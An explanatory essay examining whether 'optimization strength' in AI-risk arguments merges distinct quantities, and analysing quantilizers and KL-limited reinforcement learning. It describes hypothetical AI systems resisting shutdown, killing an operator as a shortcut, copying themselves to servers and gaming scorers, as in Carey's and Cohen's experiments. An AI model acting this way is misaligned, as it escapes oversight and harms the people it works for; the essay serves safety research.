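# What "optimization strength" means in arguments about AI risk

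## The argument and the five quantities inside "optimization strength"

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), optimization means steering toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. A chess program steers toward won games, and a route planner toward short drives. Systems differ in how hard they steer, and some researchers hold that this strength makes an AI both useful and dangerous. The pessimistic argument is that a weak optimizer is safe but changes little, while one strong enough to transform the world is too strong to be safe. Transforming the world here means changing the economy, science or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. If the argument holds, nobody can get the largest benefits of AI just by keeping its optimization weak.

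"Optimization strength" can mean at least five things here: how many options a system selects from, how many subjects it is competent in, how far its behavior departs from what people would do, how freely it acts without approval, and over how long a period it works. Whether the argument holds depends on how strongly these five quantities are correlated.

### The argument in premises

The best-known version is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky has called the problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He points out that a sponge is very safe, but owning one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world with a stronger AI six months later. He concludes that whoever builds the first powerful AI must use it for something big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous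 one. His illustration is burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that AI runs on), which he does not recommend and offers only as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argues that any AI able to do this is no longer "passively safe", meaning safe merely because it is weak. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in properties that actively prevent it.

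Other writers reach a similar conclusion without appealing to a race between laboratories. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes hard for it. Estimation error and imperfect specification both leave a gap between what developers intend and the objective that a model learns. Strong enough optimization turns that gap into failure, at a point nobody can identify beforehand, so the paper calls for a limit on optimization itself in general-purpose AI. The essay *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* claims more modestly that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent achieves more of it. Safety would then mean giving up some performance, but a safe agent could still achieve plenty.

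Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Danger: a system whose optimization strength exceeds some level D is unsafe, unless someone has learned how to give it the right goals.
2. Capability: a system can bring about transformative results only if its optimization strength exceeds some level T.
3. Order: T is at least as high as D.
4. Therefore no system is both transformative and safe by reason of its weakness.

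The argument requires systems to become dangerous at a lower level of strength than the level at which they become transformative. If danger rose only slowly with strength, a wide range of systems could be both transformative and tolerably safe. The argument also depends on what T stands for. Yudkowsky's target is an act that stops all rival builders, which is much narrower than transforming the economy or science. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expected that people would first use such systems to create great wealth and useful scientific advances. Someone can accept that no weak system could stop every rival and still think that a weak system could transform medicine.

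The steps are valid if "optimization strength" means the same thing throughout. An argument about drinks shows how they can fail otherwise. Strong drinks make people drunk, and only a strong drink keeps a driver awake all night, so any drink that keeps a driver awake all night makes the driver drunk. "Strong" refers to alcohol in the first premise and caffeine in the second, and coffee is a counterexample. The AI argument can fail in the same way. If x is the quantity that brings danger and y is the quantity that brings capability, a system with y above T and x below D satisfies both premises and refutes the conclusion. To rule out such a system, the argument needs a further premise that links the two quantities: whenever y exceeds T, x also exceeds D. In the drinks example, every drink with enough caffeine to keep a driver awake all night would also have to contain enough alcohol to make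 the driver drunk.

Such a link might hold as a matter of logic, only for the systems that current training methods tend to produce, or only because developers find it profitable to build systems that are high on everything. Yudkowsky defends the second version. He says nobody can train a system to drive red cars and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because any algorithm that drives one will drive the other. In the dialogue, Ngo doubted that this point carries over, and thought people could build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what proving theorems and manipulating humans have in common will imagine the two skills to be more separate than they are. Ngo accepted this but said we also tend to lump abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky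 agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear.

Ignorance can mislead in either direction, so it doesn't tell us which abilities can be built separately. Yudkowsky also conceded that a superhuman prover of formal theorems that is not an agent would plausibly be much easier to build. He said he would turn to that research at once if a machine-checkable proof were all it took to save the world. On his account, the link is therefore a claim about particular abilities and particular ways of building AI, and evidence can bear on it.

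### Five quantities

Search power is the number of candidate answers or plans from which a system in effect selects. Someone who looks at three hundred flats before renting one has more search power than someone with the same taste who looks at three. Researchers measure it in samples or in bits. Picking the best of n candidates comes to about log₂ n bits, so picking the best of eight is 3 bits, and each doubling of n adds one more. The scorer ranks the candidates. It may be exact, like the rules of chess that determine who has won, or a learned approximation of what is wanted, like a model that predicts which of two answers a customer would prefer.

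Breadth is the range of subjects and tasks in which a system is competent. A country doctor who can manage taxes, wiring and sick children has more breadth than a chess grandmaster who can't manage any of them. One can measure breadth by counting the kinds of task on which a system reaches a fixed standard, such as the performance of the median skilled adult.

Distance from a human prior takes a little mathematics. The human prior, or base distribution, is the set of probabilities that human behavior gives to each possible action; in practice researchers often take these from a model trained to imitate people. Call the probability of action a under the human prior p(a), and its probability under the AI system q(a). The density ratio q(a)/p(a) is how many times likelier the action is under the system than under the base distribution. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average,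 over the system's own actions, of the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · ln( q(a) / p(a) )

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a clerk who answers complaints apologizes in 99 of 100 replies and threatens the customer in the other one. An AI that apologizes half the time and threatens half the time has a density ratio of 50 on threats and about 0.5 on apologies, and its KL divergence from the clerk is about 1.6 nats.

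The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose threats have a probability of one in a billion under the human prior and one in a thousand under the AI. The density ratio is then a million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because it averages over the AI's behavior and the AI rarely makes threats. Quantilizers, a design for limited optimizers, rely on a cap on the density ratio because it limits how much likelier any single disaster can become. A cap on the KL divergence limits only an average, so it can still allow a rare catastrophe.

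Search power is different from distance from human behavior, though the two are easy to confuse because selecting hard from human behavior also moves a system away from it. A chess engine may examine millions of positions and then play the move any club player would play. A program that picks legal moves at random does no searching, yet it plays very differently from humans.

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A branch manager who reports once a quarter has more of it than a trainee whose supervisor signs every letter. One could measure it by counting the actions between approvals. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead offer a six-level scale, from a system that can act only as the person in charge dictates to one that performs every task without oversight.

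Time horizon is two quantities. The task horizon is how long a task takes, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. The optimization horizon is how far into the future training rewards the system for the consequences of its actions. A mason who works on a cathedral for thirty years and is paid by the day has a long task horizon and a short optimization horizon. Someone who spends ten minutes planting an oak for timber that will be ready in a century has a short task horizon and a long optimization horizon. Evaluators can estimate an AI's task horizon by timing people on the tasks it completes. They can determine its optimization horizon from the training set-up if they know when the rewards arrived and what they were for, but this doesn't necessarily tell them how far ahead the finished system looks.

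### Goal-directedness and access

Two further properties often get mixed into talk of strong optimization. One is goal-directedness, a system's tendency to prefer some outcomes in the world and to act to bring them about, which is different from skill. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists the two as separate properties of the potentially dangerous AI systems it discusses: "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, and "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Scientist AI design uses a similar division with three parts.

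Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, gives a test for goal-directedness that requires no assumptions about what happens inside the machine. A system "wants" an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. One can measure this property by varying the obstacles and seeing how often the same outcome occurs.

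Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, then argues that a system can hardly be capable of long tasks without being goal-directed. Long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in ways nobody planned for, so a system that finishes them must keep turning back toward its target, which is what wanting amounts to. That seems too strong. A language model that suggests ways around an obstacle to one result will suggest ways to the opposite result if the user asks for that. It can handle obstacles, but the user sets the target and can change it with each request. The danger Soares describes, a system that treats its own shutdown as another obstacle, requires a target that stays the same when people try to change it. A critical review posted under the essay lists other ways to avoid this danger: an AI might pursue a distant goal but care more about acting with integrity, developers might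 build the drive so that it doesn't extend to betraying them, or they might keep people in the loop and not build systems that pursue long-term goals alone.

In a conversation reported in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the danger comes from the raw difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to look for it in the AI that decides and acts. On this view, a powerful plan is dangerous even if it comes from a system that only prints plans. This argument depends on search power and not on goal-directedness, so two people who agree that "strong optimization is dangerous" may be making quite different claims.

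Access is what a system can affect, such as files, networks, money and machines. Some authors call this "affordances". A brilliant prisoner without a telephone has skill but no access. One reader objected that if intelligence were defined as the power to shape the world, amputating someone's limbs would reduce their intelligence. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that the amputee loses optimization power but not intelligence, which he described as the efficient use of whatever resources one has. Another reader said they might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably nothing better than a litter on a desert island.

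Permissions are easy to list, so access is relatively easy to measure and limit. Yudkowsky doubts that limits would help for long. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently capable system with any medium-bandwidth channel to the world will gain overwhelming power. This claim adds another link, from skill to access, which might also hold for only some systems.

### Measuring optimization in bits

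Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed measuring optimization power with a single number. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, gives a small example. If a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so it scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20. The score always depends on a default, which is how likely each outcome would be without optimization. The example treats the outcomes as equally likely. When they aren't, one replaces the share with the probability that a result at least as good would have happened anyway. If one of the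 top two outcomes would have happened half of the time without optimization, the same achievement scores 1 bit.

People choose that default without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that humans give little credit for solutions that look obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would find hard, because they measure from their own level rather than from random noise. The boundary of the system also matters. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue optimized once, when they built it, but the computer had to optimize anew in every game.

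The most damaging objection is that the number measures the outcome but not how hard it was to reach. A commenter on the 2023 review imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. By Yudkowsky's formula, someone who presses the first button exerts vastly more optimization power than someone who presses the second, though both are equally easy to press.

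Yudkowsky faced similar complaints in 2008. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the ground slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be nearly impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Tim Tyler added that if you ignore the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky accepted that the number does not measure effort and said that he never meant it to. Difficulty varies from one mind to another, and he wanted a quantity that does not depend on who is searching.

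The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores ways to include how much better one outcome is than another, but leaves the problem open. In one version, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. In another, which builds on work by John Wentworth, rescaling the numbers that represent the preferences changes the number of bits, even though the preferences stay the same.

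The two-button example is a bigger problem for the argument about AI risk than the technical difficulties are. If "optimization strength" means bits in Yudkowsky's sense, the capability premise is true almost by definition, because a transformed world is unlikely by default and anything that brings it about scores high. But the danger premise then covers everything that brings about a rare and excellent result, including the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and there is no reason to believe it. If "optimization strength" instead means search power, the number of candidates considered, the danger premise becomes plausible again, because picking the top candidate from a long list is how flaws in a scorer come to matter. The capability premise then needs evidence, since the person at the buttons got utopia by choosing between two candidates, which is 1 bit of search. Real problems seldom come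 with such buttons, but the amount of search a given result takes still depends on the problem and on what the searcher already knows.

### Search at run time and optimization in training

What a searcher already knows may come from earlier optimization. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes two ways a system can find a good answer. A direct optimizer searches when it meets the problem. For example, a chess program unrolls a tree of possible moves, scores them, picks the best, and starts over at the next turn. An amortized optimizer uses a function, fitted earlier in training, that maps problems to solutions. At run time it applies the function once, which takes little computation. A doctor searches directly when working through a textbook's list of possible diagnoses, but relies on something like amortized optimization when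 years of cases make it possible to recognize measles at a glance.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the solution its scorer rates highest, while an amortized optimizer becomes only a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. As the model gets better at imitating internet text, it will produce a better imitation of present-day people guessing at such a textbook. More computing power can therefore take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its past behavior, while an amortized one should stay near what it learned. Millidge expects the amortized optimizer to be safer for that reason.

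The contrast is less clean in practice. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, ran a search on top of networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. People mix habit and deliberation similarly. Millidge also allows that training might produce a network that searches internally, so a system could look amortized when it isn't. And training data doesn't have to come from people. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward whatever earned reward, can build in behavior far from the human prior, which the finished system then produces without searching at run time.

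The distinction bears on what people can increase in an AI system. In the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said that "cranking up" an AI meant running the same program with larger loops on more GPUs. People could do that with DeepMind's game-playing programs but not with GPT-3, which was partly why he thought the truly dangerous AI would look different from GPT-3. Some language models can now use more computing power in a similar way. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before they answer, and they can reason for longer when given more computing power. Millidge had already described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization. A present-day model thus combines a great deal of optimization from training with a variable amount of search at run time, so if someone says only that its optimization "strength" has increased, readers can't tell which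 of the two changed.

### Profiles in place of a single scale

These properties are worth distinguishing because they don't always move together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel show that they can at least be rated separately, and that existing systems have different profiles. They rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy has the meaning given above, and generality is breadth. Efficacy, which is close to access, combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so slight powers in the physical world rate as high as complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim, pursued directly, to aims that the agent sets for itself. As a rough proxy for goal complexity, they suggest the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured against human effort.

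| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are older, but the pattern does not depend on their age. The self-driving car is the most autonomous of the four and can do the most physical harm, but it is narrower than a chatbot. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but much narrower. The table has no column for search power or for distance from a human prior. AlphaGo would rank near the top on search power, although it rates lowest on three of the four published dimensions.

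The ratings show that one number is not enough, but four systems cannot prove that the dimensions are independent. The levels are also the judgments of two researchers, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe their efficacy matrix as a heuristic. They expect some of the dimensions to rise together. For example, better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and connecting a model to tools can quickly change its profile.

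### What a single case can show

A case counts against the merged notion of optimization strength when one quantity is high but the expected danger or capability does not appear, as with an AI that searches enormously and threatens nobody, or one that works alone for weeks and achieves little. Such a case shows that the quantity is not sufficient, but the quantity could still contribute to harm, since danger may well depend on a combination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, advise against full autonomy except where a system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are aligned and limited. Harm from a system that is low on some quantity shows that the quantity is not necessary. The most valuable experiments vary one quantity and hold the others fixed, because they show what that quantity contributes.

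Scale limits all of this evidence. MIRI warns that problems of highly intelligent systems may not show up at lower, safer levels, so two quantities that vary separately in a game program might still be inseparable in a system able to remake an economy. Carlsmith replies in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that the systems that matter most for making AI safe are of intermediate capability, and that nobody needs to give them long-term goals that would stay safe under extreme optimization. Cases closer to transformative capability are better evidence about which of them is right.

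## Quantilizers and the limit on distance from human behavior

A quantilizer is an AI design that limits how far the system can depart from a human prior, with the limit set by its builders. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. If its instructions don't mention market crashes, it may accidentally cause one while pursuing a profit. Builders can't list everything they care about, but human traders rarely do things that crash the market, so a system that stays close to their behavior should rarely crash it either.

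### How a quantilizer chooses

The builders supply a scorer, a human prior p and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks all actions by score and keeps the top-scoring ones whose combined probability under p is q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to p. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10% of human behavior, as ranked by the scorer. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that people ever take. It never picks an action that people never take, even if that action would score higher.

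The safety guarantee follows in two steps. The top group has total probability q under the human prior, so when the quantilizer discards everything else, each remaining action becomes 1/q times likelier. (An action that straddles the cut-off gains less.) Writing Q for the quantilizer's probabilities, this means that for every action a

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the scorer misses. If c is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

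Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if a person acted, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This limit holds even if the builders don't know what the harm is.

No other rule gives the same protection with a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people, all the hidden harm might lie in that one action, and the expected harm would exceed the limit. So a safe rule must keep each action's probability within 1/q times its probability among people. The best-scoring rule that does this is a quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as that bound allows and the others none. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. She assumes only that the scorer is accurate on average over the actions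 people take, and concludes that a cautious agent preparing for the scorer's errors to fall in the worst possible places should quantilize, or do nothing if even quantilizing can't guarantee a positive result.

In a quantilizer, a single number, q, sets both search power and distance from the human prior. When q is 0.01, the system applies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of selection. Its KL divergence from the human prior is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is the same amount in another unit. Quantilizers therefore can't be used to isolate the effect of either quantity.

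### Rare successes and rare disasters

Suppose that one human plan in a million is disastrous and one in a billion would transform the world. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely as a human to choose a disastrous plan, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. The same limit applies to good plans, so the chance of a transformative plan is at most one in ten million. To make such a plan likely, the builders must lower q to about one in a billion. The limit on the chance of disaster is then a billion times one in a million, which is 1,000. Because no probability can exceed 1, this limit no longer guarantees anything.

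In the pessimistic argument, the guarantee runs out when q reaches one in a million, but the system becomes transformative only when q reaches one in a billion. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) makes the same point about a model trained on human text. Sampled once, the model is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

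Even when the guarantee is empty, the quantilizer will avoid disastrous plans if the scorer reliably ranks them low, however small q is. But in the example, the protection has to come from the scorer, because resemblance to people no longer provides any.

The result also depends on two numbers that have nothing to do with q. Let t be the share of human plans that are transformative and d the share that are disastrous. The chance of a transformative plan is at most t/q, so making one nearly certain takes a q no larger than t. At q = t, the ceiling on disaster is d/t. The guarantee therefore survives if disastrous plans are much rarer than transformative ones in the prior, and fails if they are more common. A different prior can remove the conflict, or make it worse, while q stays the same:

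| Transformative plans in the prior | Disastrous plans in the prior | q | Ceiling on a transformative plan | Ceiling on a disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | none | none |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | none | none |

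A careful and very capable group of people might supply the prior in the third row, and a capable but reckless group the one in the fourth. There is reason to doubt that the third-row prior exists, because if one expert plan in a hundred would transform the world, experts would probably have done so by now. But a model's plan costs far less than a research team's, and many good human plans fail for lack of money or time.

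Builders can try to improve the prior by telling the model to write as an unusually capable person. Jermyn expects this to produce work at the top of the human range, but also to raise the odds of bad outcomes. For example, the model might play a biologist who invents something very useful that happens to make engineered pandemics easier. A commenter on the essay suggested a gradual method, in which the model keeps learning from its own outputs so that its standard for fairly good research rises. This also moves the prior away from human behavior. If each round retrains the model on the better half of its outputs, after 30 rounds some outputs may be a billion times more likely than at the start. Jermyn found it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model.

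Another commenter replied that quantilizers are meant for tasks that don't need hard filtering, and that an unsafe training distribution is the more serious weakness. The first point seems right for modest work such as drafting a contract, where one human attempt in twenty may be good enough. But it doesn't apply to the transformative tasks in the pessimistic argument unless people already come fairly close to solving them.

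### Many steps

Most plans consist of many actions, so it matters whether the builders apply q to each action or to the whole plan. Suppose they set q = 0.5 at every step, so no single action becomes more than twice as likely. Over 30 steps, a particular sequence can become 2³⁰ (about a billion) times more likely. A sequence that people would produce once in a billion tries may become nearly certain, even though no single step looks unusual.

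In a smaller example, an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount each time, and the base distribution treats all numbers as equally likely. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution gives this a probability of 1/64, so any harm that occurs only in that case becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs with the same q, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

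Quantilizing each step separately still limits expected harm if the harms of the steps add up. With q = 0.5, each step has at most twice the expected harm of a human step, so the total also at most doubles. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to decision problems with many steps under an assumption of this kind. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

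But the harm from a series of actions isn't always the sum of the harms from each action. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Each trade is one that a person might make half the time, but the whole sequence could be the source code of a hostile AI. An independent quantilizer wouldn't produce such a sequence on purpose, but a safety rule that checks only individual trades would permit it.

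Applying q to whole plans stops this compounding, but long tasks then cause a different problem. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes an AI that must stack toy bricks beside a human operator. At each step it may place a sound brick, place a wobbly one, do nothing, or press a button that kills the operator and also places a sound brick. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button to 10⁻²⁰ per step, while each kind of brick has a probability of about one quarter. Kwa then considers only the plans that finish the tower, because finishing it is the best a quantilizer with a small enough q can do.

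Suppose the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only sound bricks work, so each step succeeds about a quarter of the time. Once the operator is dead, both kinds work, and each step succeeds about half the time. Every step after the killing therefore doubles the odds that a successful plan includes it. By 75 steps, more than 99% of successful plans include the killing, despite its tiny initial probability. For a tower of 1,000 steps, safety training would have to lower that probability to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

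If wobbly bricks never caused trouble, killing the operator would bring no advantage and would become likely only at around 10²⁰ steps. The danger therefore comes from an act that makes every later step easier, not from length alone. Kwa expects real acts that increase an AI's power, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers, to have this effect. The model leaves out human oversight and the way real training shapes plans, so its numbers are not estimates. It does show how a longer task horizon can make disastrous plans a larger share of the successful ones, even when the prior for each step stays the same.

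### Breadth, autonomy and access

The range of tasks a quantilizer works on depends on its prior and scorer, not on q. A prior that models one accountant's working days gives a narrower system than a prior that models everyone's. With q = 0.01, one quantilizer might choose chess moves and another might run a ministry. The value of q also doesn't determine what a quantilizer can reach or who checks it.

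Access affects the guarantee because the guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what people would do in the same position. A hundredfold increase in risk may be tolerable in a filing clerk's job but not in a nuclear plant operator's. The guarantee also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One trader selling is usually harmless, but the market may fall if ten thousand copies of an AI sell in the same second.

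Autonomy determines what happens after a quantilizer draws a plan. If the ceiling is one disaster in 10,000 plans, a company that runs a million plans could see about 100 disasters. A reviewer who reads each plan before it runs might catch many of them, but adding the reviewer doesn't change q.

One worry about limited optimizers is that an agent that only has to reach some standard could do so by building a maximizer, which would be very good at reaching it. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. This answer works well if the distribution models shopkeepers, but less well if it models AI researchers, because building strong optimizers is part of their job.

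### When quantilizing beats imitation or full optimization

The 1/q bound limits harm, but it doesn't show whether quantilizing is worthwhile. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares quantilizing with imitating people and with choosing the top-scoring action. In this analysis, true performance is the score plus a hidden part that the score omits. The human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their hidden losses average at most k.

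If the hidden part can only lower performance, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q. Suppose that human plans score $100 on average and cause an average hidden loss of $1 (k = $1). Imitation is then worth $99. If the top tenth of plans score $150 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is worth at least $150 − $10 = $140. If the top hundredth score $180 on average, selecting harder with q = 0.01 raises the average score but lowers the guarantee to $180 − $100 = $80.

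Carey finds that this advantage disappears under other assumptions. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Human behavior may then look acceptable on average because rare, enormous benefits offset rare, enormous harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. General, autonomous work seems to fall under this last case, since it involves actions that can have large, unforeseen effects.

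Carey also tested the design in three simulated environments where the score differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, the real aim was to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the points in the game, while true performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

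The full optimizers exploited the score in all three environments. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers in every environment, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only environment where the theory predicted an advantage, so the experiments give the theory little support. One likely reason is that Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The pinball data held 380 games, so the top hundredth was only about four games.

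The shortage gets worse as q shrinks. Builders with a good generative model can sample as many plans as they like, but they need about 1/q samples to find one in the top fraction q. Jermyn points out that this takes a lot of computation for few bits of selection, since a billion samples give about 30 bits. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

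### Soft optimization and short plans

In a 2023 defense of "soft optimization", Jeremy Gillen proposes choosing q from evidence about the scorer. Before using a learned scorer, builders can test it on human plans it hasn't seen and work out a limit on its average error. With a better scorer, the AI may select harder, which means using a smaller q. In Gillen's toy example with 40 policies, the best q falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the scorer improves. Sometimes the best policy avoids the highest scores, because the estimates there are too noisy.

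On this view, an AI should optimize less in unfamiliar situations, and its builders wouldn't have to specify all human values to give it a limited task. Gillen has in mind tasks like running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem to assist AI safety researchers. He concedes that using a great deal of optimization would require very high certainty about the scorer, and that people would be tempted to get around the limit. Under his proposal, the safe level of optimization depends on how much is known about the scorer, so better testing can raise it, but the proposal doesn't show that it can rise far enough for transformative work.

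A 2021 essay in the same list objects that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer restricted to short plans. There are about 2ⁿ plans that take n bits to write down. If the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions, each of these has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best of them. Conversely, an optimizer that can output about n bits can name a plan as good as the quantilizer's. In a fixed pseudo-random list of plans, one of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and stating its position takes only about n bits. A q of one in a billion therefore corresponds to about 30 bits of output (roughly four typed letters) plus a constant. The essay calls quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs was not a satisfactory way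 to control it.

The equivalence concerns performance, and half of it depends on a prior that favors short descriptions, which a prior based on human behavior need not do. "Poison the reservoir," for example, is a short plan that people almost never carry out. A quantilizer over actual human behavior would keep it rare, while an optimizer limited to short plans would not. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the design as Taylor intended it, but it does apply if the base distribution gives simple plans more probability than people do.

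### Learned imitations of people

Developers don't have the true distribution of human behavior, so they use a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an AI can stay close to such a model and still be far from human behavior. They study reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence from a base model, the usual way to fine-tune language models.

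KL divergence depends on whose actions one averages over. Training an imitator keeps KL(human‖model) small, so the model gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but this does little to stop it from giving a small probability to things people never do. Suppose people never threaten customers, and the model threatens one customer in a million but otherwise matches them. KL(human‖model) is then about a millionth of a nat. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from people, KL(AI‖human), is infinite because it sometimes threatens a customer.

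Quantilizers have the same problem. If people cause a certain disaster once in a trillion plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 should cause it at most once in ten billion. But if the rate in the model of human behavior is one in a million, the limit rises to one in 10,000.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter ones. One such explanation is that people behave as they always have until some new event occurs, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't count against this explanation, because the event has never happened. If stating the extra rule takes 50 bits, the explanation must get at least about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the weight given to the ordinary one. An AI can therefore wait for the event and then follow the reward-maximizing policy for any length of time,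 with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 50 bits. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base model. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, continuing it used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

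Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would include a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The AI therefore probably diverged more from real people than from the base model. Longer conversations with the same total budget had an equal or larger share of empty replies, so a small divergence per word is little reassurance. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

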